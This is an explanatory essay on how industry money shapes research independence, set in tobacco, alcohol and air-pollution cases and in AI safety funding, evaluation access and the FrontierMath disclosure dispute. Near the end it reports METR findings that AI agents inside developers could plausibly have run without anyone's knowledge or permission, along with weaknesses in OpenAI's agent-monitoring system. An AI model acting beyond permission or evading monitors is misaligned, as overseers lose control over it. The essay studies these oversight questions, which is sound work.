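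Leaked documents show that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain topics. Such rules could affect academics who write papers with Google's staff, but they are not evidence about the effect of grants. Google seems to accept that funding can bias research when a competitor pays, since it dismissed critical work by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival, funded it.

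Mohamed Abdalla had the kind of industry ties that he and his brother thought would discourage criticism. He had interned at Google, and some of his funding came from the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI centre that gets about a third of its money from industry. The brothers' paper nevertheless criticises the institute by name for saying little about the ethical problems its funders cause.

### What happens to researchers who start with industry money

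AI safety fellowships are too new to show how company money affects a career over several decades. Alcohol companies have funded young scientists for much longer. *The ‘snowball effect’* (Mitchell and McCambridge, 2021) reports interviews with seven researchers who first accepted the industry's money as doctoral students or for their earliest grants. The seven were part of a 2019 study of 37 alcohol researchers and were by then in the middle or late stages of their careers. Their early experiences dated from about 1970 to 2010.

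Most of the seven researchers had approached the industry themselves. Other funding for new researchers was scarce, and applying seemed normal because their supervisors and friends did it. The grants were often small; one researcher's first award paid for travel to a conference. All seven said the funders had not interfered with their studies.

The first grant often led to further ties with industry. Five of the seven researchers were later invited to advise industry bodies, and all five accepted. Five also attended industry events with their expenses paid. Some received later grants without an open competition, through people they had come to know. Mitchell and McCambridge call this the snowball effect. One researcher said that without an early grant, "my career would have looked very different".

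The funding also harmed the researchers' reputations. As attitudes changed, colleagues became suspicious of industry-funded work, and some of the researchers lost opportunities. One described worrying "all the time" that somebody would dismiss a finding because of who had paid for it. Most of the researchers had not foreseen this when they applied for the money. A young AI researcher who takes a fellowship today cannot know how people will regard it in 2050 either.

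The comparison with alcohol research may understate the influence of AI fellowships. The alcohol researchers mostly dealt with separate grant-making bodies and stayed at their universities, whereas an Anthropic fellow works with a mentor from the company and may well go on to work there. A similar dependence could therefore develop faster.

However, Mitchell and McCambridge did not measure whether the seven criticised the alcohol industry less than they otherwise would have. They could have started by comparing the seven's publications with those of the fourteen people in the larger study who had never taken industry money or worked with the industry. The study also depends on memory, and a scientist whose views softened over thirty years might not have noticed. McCambridge had taken part in public debates about industry funding, which may have affected what people told the interviewer. The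 interviews contain some evidence of independence. Industry research funders occasionally tried to influence the scientific committees that awarded grants, and the researchers on those committees said they had refused. Some later stopped taking the money.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In one AI case, a contract limited what researchers could say about the funding itself. The nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. At the time, the best models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support for creating the test until that announcement.

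A month later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was preparing for independent tests.

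Epoch's explanations of the contract differ slightly. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, wrote on LessWrong that the contract "specifically prevented us" from revealing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. The clarification states that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, asked for it before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. It adds that Epoch had always been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. By both accounts, OpenAI decided when the public could learn that it had sponsored the test.

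OpenAI's access mattered because a company that has the answers can test every experimental version of a model against them and keep the changes that help. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, but this kind of testing doesn't require training on them. Some contributors might have declined to write problems on those terms, but they never had the chance to decide.

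Nothing in this episode shows that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch altered a result. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at the time that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 itself. The contract had delayed disclosure, but it did not stop Epoch's staff from expressing doubt about a client's headline figure, even though doing so was awkward. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder, so he seems to have thought better terms were available.

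Epoch promised to disclose such arrangements in future and continued to work for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two OpenAI projects for 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data, but gives no amounts. Epoch says it relies mainly on donations. Its largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, whose listed grants since 2022 total about $48 million.

Coefficient Giving does not sell AI, but its founders and main backers, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have owned part of Anthropic, which does. Moskovitz was an early investor. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. A safety group that refuses money from every AI developer can therefore still receive money that the AI boom created.

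### The money from Anthropic's shares

Much more of this money may soon arrive. In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the listing price. In January, Fortune (2026) had cited estimates of the founders' wealth that made the same pledge worth about $21 billion.

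Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation. The board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and says none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving.

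Anthropic's employees may give billions more, and the company matches their gifts of shares. Many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price could fall before then.

Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety groups. Many of the likely donors care about malaria or animal welfare, and Anthropic's main example of a problem its fund might address is AI's effect on jobs. But even a small fraction of the money would transform the field. 1% of the founders' pledge would be about $1.1 billion, some 30 times the total for the Alignment Project's 60 grants.

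Critics fear that groups living on this money will become unable to say that Anthropic should be constrained. A group could still recommend better tests, which would cost the company little. Recommending a legal limit on the size of new models would be harder, because it might sharply reduce the value of the shares that fund the group's staff. The founders' generosity makes this worse, because the causes they plan to support have four times as much at stake in the company's success as they do. If Anthropic's share price halved before the founders gave their shares away, the founders would lose about $14 billion and the causes would lose $56 billion. A charity that had already received its gift and sold the shares would not have this worry, though it might hope for another gift.

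Donors could also change the field without influencing any group. People who built Anthropic presumably believe it should exist, so they will tend to give to groups that agree. Groups that want Anthropic to stop will grow more slowly. Holman and Bruner described the same selection among heart researchers, and it would work even if every donor and recipient were sincere.

Anthropic's founders have a great deal of control over it, so a group that took their money and then called for limits on Anthropic would be criticising its own funders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate company, owned jointly by the founders, that has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to Anthropic's stockholders, although a trust intended to be independent can appoint most of the board.

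Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's latest version, has acknowledged that employees "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer could therefore own no shares in Anthropic and have no contract with it, but still get most of its budget from people who work there.

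There is less evidence that this dependence has already silenced anyone or deprived them of funding. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. She may be right, but a funder could also think that campaigning for a pause is ineffective or mistaken. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how Coefficient Giving treats similar campaigns that don't threaten an AI company.

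The new donors might make the field less dependent. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it provides a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and it has asked others to correct its blind spots. Several thousand employees are unlikely to share all of its opinions, or all of the founders'. But many of them will be too busy to investigate charities themselves, and if they give their money to Coefficient Giving or a similar adviser to distribute, funding will become more concentrated.

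### Critics with something to lose

Some people do criticise the companies they depend on, and some have suffered for it. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Imperial Tobacco withdrew its usual support for a University of Toronto law conference after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. In December 2020 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said that Google had fired her after she resisted its efforts to suppress her research on discrimination by AI language systems. Gebru was an employee, so her case is better evidence of how criticism affects careers than of how it affects grants. A single dismissal can still affect many people, because others in similar jobs hear about it.

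A more recent critic gave up his shares. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. In his resignation post, which drew more than 115 million views, he warned that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

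Coxon's case shows that money does not silence everyone, and suggests that he expected people to believe him more readily without the shares. Axios notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares secure. But resignations reveal only the people willing to leave, and others with the same doubts may stay and say nothing because they have a mortgage to pay.

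Researchers who still work with developers also publish unwelcome results, as Apollo Research did in its study of o3. Transformer published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving, its main funder. Even METR, which refuses payment from AI companies, depends on them for access.

Much of the criticism from people inside these relationships concerns technical faults. OpenAI could adopt the extra checks that the o3 study recommended and carry on with its business. Calling for a company to stop training such models, or for a government to make it stop, is a bigger step. Coxon issued his broad warning as he left, and Coefficient Giving does not fund Elmore's group, which wants a pause. One would expect this pattern if dependence discouraged the more threatening kind of criticism, but also if people who want AI development to stop seldom choose to work with AI companies.

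### How to detect silence

A researcher who deletes a paragraph criticising a funder rarely leaves a record of it. Even a lawsuit that opened a company's files would reveal little about a scientist who decided to be careful without ever being threatened.

An anonymous survey could help, especially a list experiment, which doesn't require anyone to admit to holding back criticism. Half the participants, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth: "I have held back criticism of an AI company because I or my employer depended on it." If the first group averages 1.8 and the second averages 2.0, then about 20% of researchers have held back, although no one can tell which ones. Detecting a share that small reliably would take roughly 400 people in each group, which would be hard to recruit in a small field.

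Secret agreements are easier to uncover. During the FrontierMath dispute, a LessWrong commenter suggested asking organisations whether they had any undisclosed funders and letting them answer yes, no or "can't reply". An organisation bound by a confidentiality clause could give the third answer without breaching the clause. Developers could also publish how many outside researchers asked for access, how many they turned down or cut off, and why. Outsiders could then check whether critics fared worse than others with similar proposals.

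For groups that receive Anthropic-derived money, the most useful test would compare how they treat Anthropic with how they treat its competitors. Suppose a group criticised Anthropic in 10 of 40 reports and OpenAI in 12 of 40. After a large gift from Anthropic's founders, it criticises Anthropic in 4 of the next 40 and OpenAI in 12 again. If the group had become more timid in general, it would have criticised OpenAI less too. Anthropic might have started behaving better, but then groups without Anthropic-derived money should also have criticised it less. The count should separate complaints about particular faults from calls for binding limits, since a group could keep complaining about faults long after it had stopped calling for limits.

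This comparison needs a record of what each group said before it received the money. There is still time to make that record, because many Anthropic employees cannot donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

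## Which funding arrangements protect independence?

Most funders say the researchers they pay are independent. One way to check is to ask who controls the amount of money, the topics, the choice of grantees, the data, publication and grant renewal. A funder can give up control of several of these and still have plenty of influence through the others.

An eminent advisory board chose most of the tobacco research council's grantees, but the companies kept control of the budget and the publicity. The board's reputation made both more useful to them. Inder Verma, a gene-therapy researcher at the Salk Institute, told Science that he had applied for a grant because he respected the people who would judge his application. The virologist Ronald Luftig applied because he knew a very good scientist on the board. Honest reviewers thus attracted good researchers to a programme whose purpose neither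 group had chosen.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The American settlements and rulings that closed the council did not bind Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells cigarettes outside the United States. In 2017 PMI pledged $80 million a year for 12 years to a new research body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation's first president, Derek Yach, had written that "academic naivete about tobacco companies' intentions is no longer excusable". The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation, and *Heated tobacco products* records that the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada also refused in January 2018.

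A funder that has pledged money for 12 years has less to threaten, but it can still restrict what the money is used for. In *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) found that the foundation's 2018 agreement with Philip Morris International (PMI) made the money conditional on research into "tobacco harm reduction". This means getting smokers to switch to less dangerous nicotine products, which PMI also sells, and it leaves out taxes and advertising bans. A 2020 amendment changed the description of the foundation from "free from influence" by PMI to "free from improper influence", and added a clause confirming that it could exchange information with its donor.

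Legg and colleagues followed the foundation for four years and collected more than 700 documents. They searched its research for seven kinds of work that tend to suit an industry, such as studies that blame individuals for a problem or present the industry's products as the solution, and found examples of all seven. These examples don't show how common each kind was, and a publicly funded scientist who believed in e-cigarettes might have written many of the same sentences. The wording of PMI's agreement with the foundation is better evidence because it shows what the two had agreed to.

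The foundation's attempts to publish in scientific journals tested its independence. In November 2018 the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* stopped accepting papers from authors funded by the tobacco industry. *The New International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health (IJERPH) Policy* (2018), which announced the ban, extended it to groups that tobacco companies support. Less than a year later, the foundation's public relations firm asked the journal to let Yach edit a special issue and pick most of the contributors from among the foundation's grantees. The journal agreed, while noting that it did not publish tobacco-funded studies. It cancelled the issue only after researchers at the University of Bath complained. The managing editor said that the journal had not realised PMI was a tobacco company.

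Six months later, the same journal began another special issue, on technology and mental health. Two of its three guest editors worked at a centre in Catania, Italy, that the foundation supported. The first paper was about technology for quitting smoking, and its authors acknowledged their funding source. The journal conceded that the paper broke its policy but declined to withdraw it, partly because they had done so and partly because the journal had not displayed the policy prominently enough. In 2021 it rewrote the policy to allow tobacco money for research on other subjects.

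Yach's collection eventually appeared in another journal, *Drugs and Alcohol Today*, in 2020. Foundation staff or grantees had written all nine papers. Seven mentioned a link to the foundation, but only one disclosed that PMI funded it. The guest editor had worked for British American Tobacco until the year before, and the editor-in-chief's consultancy had received $100,000 from the foundation. In February 2021 the publisher attached an expression of concern to all nine papers. It also admitted that the journal had failed to print a funding statement submitted with one of them.

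In these cases, PMI paid the foundation, the foundation paid a company linked to the University of Catania, and that company supported a research centre whose staff wrote papers. A reader of those papers might see only the name of a university. The foundation also changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024, according to STOP's *Paying Lip Service to Publication Ethics* (2021).

### The Health Effects Institute

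Defenders of industry money have a much better example in the Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit that studies air pollution. Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates the exhaust from their vehicles, have jointly funded it since 1980. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes the two contributions as typically balanced. Other companies and public bodies support particular programmes.

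According to *About HEI*, the Health Effects Institute's sponsors help set research priorities, but independent experts select, oversee and review the studies. The institute also takes no position on policy because, it explains, its board feared people would read later results as mere support for positions it had already taken.

The hardest test of these rules was a dispute over a study of six American cities. Harvard researchers had followed more than 8,000 people for 14 to 16 years and found that mortality was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, as Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel* recounts. A second study, using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 people, also linked fine particles to early death. The EPA relied on both studies in 1997 when it set its first limits on these particles. Industry groups wanted to see the underlying data, but the Harvard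 team had promised its participants confidentiality.

The EPA, industry and Congress all called for the institute to repeat the analysis, and its reanalysts got access to all the data without making people's health records public. Their 2000 report put the difference in mortality between the cities at 28%, and the association persisted under other statistical models. The reanalysts did find complications. The association was weaker among better-educated people, and in the larger study sulphur dioxide was also linked to mortality. But the main result held, and the institute's industrial sponsors had good reason to dislike it. The American Lung Association, which campaigns for stricter limits, later cited the reanalysis in its comments on a proposed federal rule.

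A reanalysis can easily be a hostile act. Legg and colleagues worked from a list of corporate tactics that includes obtaining the raw data behind unwelcome studies and reanalysing it. This reanalysis was credible because the opposing sides had accepted the same referee before they knew the result.

Still, the institute's reputation rests partly on its own claims. The Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) credits its research with a "prominent and critical role" in American air quality standards, which seems fair for the six cities work. Congress was less sure in the early years and requested a review from GAO, the government's audit office. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) examined whether the institute's research was good and relevant, whether it had reduced disputes, and whether it was worth the cost.

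The arrangement also gives its sponsors a say in the agenda. The institute's strategic plan for 2020–2025 drew on consultations with its sponsors in the EPA and industry, among others. Two sponsors with opposing interests can correct each other's bias about whether exhaust fumes kill people, but they are less likely to correct a blind spot they share. Neither a carmaker nor an agency that regulates exhaust has much reason to ask whether a city would be better off with fewer cars. The balance also depends on the government wanting an honest answer. The institute's energy programme has money from the EPA, ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton, according to HEI Energy's *Sponsors*. If an administration wanted to loosen the rules on oil and gas, nearly all of those sponsors would want the same result.

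### Several funders

Having many funders gives little protection if they all want the same thing. The tobacco research council had several funders, as does the International Life Sciences Institute, which has long taken money from food and drink companies and describes itself as neutral. *Pushing partnerships* reports that the confectionery company Mars gave up its membership at the end of 2018 and said publicly that the institute was involved in "advocacy-led studies".

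An intermediary between funder and researcher can help protect independence. Interphone, an international study of mobile phones and brain tumours, received some of its money from phone manufacturers and operators through the International Union Against Cancer. *Mobile phones and head tumours* quotes the study's protocol, which let the funders learn the results at most seven days before publication, in confidence, and only alongside other groups such as consumer organisations. This was a good safeguard but an incomplete one, because several of the study's authors also received separate money from phone companies in their own countries.

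AI safety groups often cite varied funding as a safeguard. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters and argues that the mixture will help the group withstand changes in the funding climate. It does not give each funder's share, which readers would need to judge that claim. Suppose a group with a budget of $10 million accepts no more than 20% from any one source. If a funder leaves in anger, the group loses up to $2 million and can probably survive. But if three of its five funders hold shares in AI developers, a fall in those shares could cost the group up to $6 million at once, and all three may dislike the same report. A cap works better if it applies to the combined contribution of funders with a common interest. Having more funders also adds work, since five funders mean five applications and five sets of reports, which a team of four may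 not manage.

### Disclosure

The simplest safeguard is to require researchers to say who paid them. It fails when researchers don't disclose their funding, and journals rarely have the means to check. *Keep it a secret*, which analyses a small set of leaked documents, found that PMI's Japanese affiliate had used a third company to pay for university academics' study of smoking cessation. The academics did not declare the relationship in a later publication, so its readers would not have known about it without the leak.

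A public database of each researcher's financial interests would make such omissions easier to catch. Almost every other safeguard requires disclosure, but even complete disclosure does little by itself. A reader who learns that PMI paid for a study can distrust it, but cannot tell what the researchers would have found with other funding or which studies they would have done instead.

### Refusing the money

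A stricter approach is sequestration, which means cutting all financial ties between scientists and an industry. American scientists argued about this in the 1990s. In a 1992 survey by the American Medical Association, 52 of the 95 medical schools that replied were receiving tobacco money. In 1994, according to Science, a panel of the National Cancer Advisory Board urged the federal government to stop funding cancer research organisations that accepted it. Paul Calabresi, who chaired the panel, wanted to apply the rule to individual scientists too. Another member, Erwin Bettinghaus, disagreed. Early in his career he had taken money from the civil defence department when colleagues said that no one should, and he doubted that anyone could write hard-and-fast rules.

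The most prominent scientist on the other side was Sydney Brenner, one of the founders of molecular biology. Philip Morris had promised his new institute in California $15 million a year for 15 years, or $225 million in all. By the time he spoke to Science about the funding, the institute had dropped Philip Morris from its name. Brenner, who had emphysema that he thought tobacco had almost certainly caused, told the journal that the money came without conditions and that very few people would simply give scientists money and let them work.

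Brenner's terms were excellent by most of the six measures. He chose the topics and the staff, and he did not have to please anyone to get next year's money. The critics objected to the use a cigarette company could make of his name, and no clause about academic freedom would have addressed that objection.

The American Thoracic Society announced that, from December 1995, its two journals would not review papers funded by the tobacco industry. The *British Medical Journal* called the decision "misguided" and warned that reviewers of the evidence would reach biased conclusions if journals systematically suppressed some studies. The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt asked where the rule would end, and whether scientists could still take money from cigarette taxes. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan defended the ban, but only for journals whose mission was to prevent lung disease.

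The *British Medical Journal* reversed its policy in 2013 and stopped considering tobacco-funded research. Some universities have also restricted tobacco funding. *How research institutions are protecting themselves from the tobacco industry's fake science* (2025) identified 23 universities with relevant policies, of which 18 strictly prohibit tobacco money, while others make exceptions for some disciplines. The search was for institutions with policies, so the figures don't show how many universities have none.

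The journal's original objection was serious, but medicine lost fairly little when tobacco money was banned, because smokers are everywhere and any competent epidemiologist with a public grant can study them. AI safety would lose much more if journals refused all work involving a developer. Apollo Research could not have tested saved versions of o3 without OpenAI, whoever paid its salaries, so a journal with that rule would have turned away some of the most damaging evidence about how developers train their models. A narrower rule that banned developers' money but let them provide access would exclude less.

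### Levies and fixed shares

A good answer to Engelhardt's question about cigarette taxes is that a company cannot withdraw a tax when it dislikes a result, and it gets no credit for paying. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which PMI chose to set up, tried to blur this difference between voluntary and compulsory funding. One of its vice-presidents compared its grants with research that the US Food and Drug Administration pays for out of compulsory fees on industry.

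California has run such a scheme for decades. In 1988 its voters raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a packet and reserved 5% of the proceeds for research, mainly on tobacco-related diseases. The money funded some of the industry's most persistent academic critics. Politicians diverted part of it to other uses in the 1990s until courts intervened. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* proposes independent funds with compulsory industry contributions for research on workplace hazards, but calls them only a partial solution.

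A small levy on AI developers would fund a lot of research. A charge of 0.1% on a developer with $50 billion in annual sales would raise $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project has awarded in total. The difficulty is political, since a legislature would have to pass the levy despite the developers' lobbying and then avoid diverting the money to other uses. A levy also moves the choice of topics to a public body, which may have its own reasons to avoid a subject. A government that hopes AI will rescue its economy might be reluctant to fund research on whether to slow AI development.

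A fixed share of a programme's budget is easier to introduce because only whoever runs the programme has to agree. When the United States began the Human Genome Project in 1990, its two government sponsors set aside 3–5% of their budgets for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. This quickly created a new academic field, whose work on genetic discrimination contributed to later laws against it. Critics complained that the scholars depended on the programme they were studying and had no reliable way to get their conclusions to lawmakers. The scholars also had little incentive to ask whether the project should go ahead, because their funding would have ended if it stopped.

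The same rule would yield between £0.8 million and £1.35 million from the Alignment Project's £27 million, or two to three grants of average size. That wouldn't pay for a large study of chatbot users, but it could fund several years of work on liability or on limits to deployment, which are cheap to study and which the calls for technical research mostly leave out. A separate panel would have to award this money to protect it from the programme's managers.

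### What money cannot supply

A researcher with a generous grant and complete freedom still cannot study records that a company withholds. The Six Cities dispute ended because the reanalysts had the data, and a much larger budget would not have settled it without that access. AI developers currently decide who gets such access, so independence depends on law as well as funding.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates as such if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator decides on each request. The company has 15 days to ask for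 changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, so 2026 is the first full year researchers could use them. The act also covers access to public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The right covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the service, and only for research on risks to the EU and on what platforms do about them. A psychologist might use it to study how teenagers use a designated chatbot, but it was not written to let researchers examine versions of a model saved partway through training.

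Researchers also need protection when they test a system without its owner's help. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for researchers who test AI models in good faith. Developers would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts, as long as they follow rules on privacy and on reporting what they find. Someone other than the developer would judge disputes. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support.

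American law has changed less. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI models, largely because it thought the obstacles came more from companies' terms of service than from copyright law. Its current exemptions run until October 2027, so researchers still lacked this one in 2026. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. But testing a chatbot for racial bias or for encouraging self-harm may not count as security research, and the policy doesn't prevent companies from closing researchers' accounts.

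### Two AI programmes compared

OpenAI alone runs its 2026 grants for research on teenage development, while the Alignment Project pools money from companies, governments and charities. The table compares both with the Health Effects Institute.

| Who controls | Health Effects Institute | OpenAI teen development grants | Alignment Project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | The EPA and vehicle makers, in balance | OpenAI | Each member of the coalition; OpenAI gave about a fifth |
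| Topics | The institute, after consulting sponsors | OpenAI sets the subject, applicants propose the study | UK AI Security Institute, with outside advisers |
| Selection | Independent experts | OpenAI | Assessment panel and board; funders may also score |
| Data | Complete for the six cities reanalysis | OpenAI, which offered no usage data | Companies supply computing |
| Publication | The institute | Researchers, who need not publish | Varies with the funder |
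| Renewal | Each sponsor | OpenAI | Each member of the coalition |

At least on paper, OpenAI has given up less control than the tobacco research council did, because the council let outsiders select the grantees. This difference is not evidence that OpenAI has worse motives, but it makes the programme's independence depend on the company's promise to welcome unfavourable findings. OpenAI could easily make that promise much more believable by letting an outside panel choose the grantees and by publishing every final report. Giving researchers usage records would involve more work and legal risk, but would also help the research more.

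The Alignment Project is closer to the Health Effects Institute. Most of its money comes from sources other than AI developers, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute could not join its panel. But a public partner protects independence best when it has a use for unfavorable findings, and the UK institute has less use for them than the EPA did. The EPA needed to know whether fine particles killed people because it had to set a legal limit on them. The UK institute sets no limits on AI models, and the UK government is also trying to attract investment from the companies that make them.

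### METR's policy on payment

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations that employees of the leading developers make or direct. Its earlier policy was less strict. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Anthropic's staff are about to give away billions, so the new rule could cost METR a lot of money.

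METR seems able to afford this rule so far. Its *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly twice the value of all the Alignment Project's grants. Few other groups could expect to raise that much. The rule's public wording also covers employees but not investors, so it does not by itself keep out money from people who own shares in a developer.

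Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates. It won't accept grants or investments from them outside those contracts, and it bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. Outsiders can understand a paid contract more easily than a favour, and a company that pays for an evaluation is less likely to treat it as a kindness. But an evaluator that depends on such contracts has to worry about getting the next one, which is the usual complaint about accountants who audit the firms that pay them.

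METR still depends on developers, because they give it free use of their models and decide what it can see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about the consequences. In the pilot it describes, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' private reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down.

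None of the four companies had the right to approve the report, an improvement on some earlier agreements that had required METR to submit evaluations for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, much as Interphone's funders did, and METR made only minor edits in response. But the companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. Any company could also have left partway through without the public finding out.

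METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected these terms and some of its later judgements. As one reader commented on the report, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One could defend each of these decisions, and METR stands by its conclusions. Yet even though no money had changed hands, this is close to what one would expect from a grantee who did not want to upset a sponsor.

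METR has still published unwelcome findings. In October 2026 it described several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, after a METR staff member and a Redwood researcher had spent three weeks testing the system. Refusing payment probably makes such reports more believable, but it doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will give the testers access again.

A regulator could remove much of this dependence by requiring developers to give qualified evaluators access and by setting rules for what developers may redact. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. It tentatively plans to repeat the pilot in late 2026. Outsiders will then be able to see if any of the four companies is missing, though they cannot know whether a fifth dropped out of the first round.
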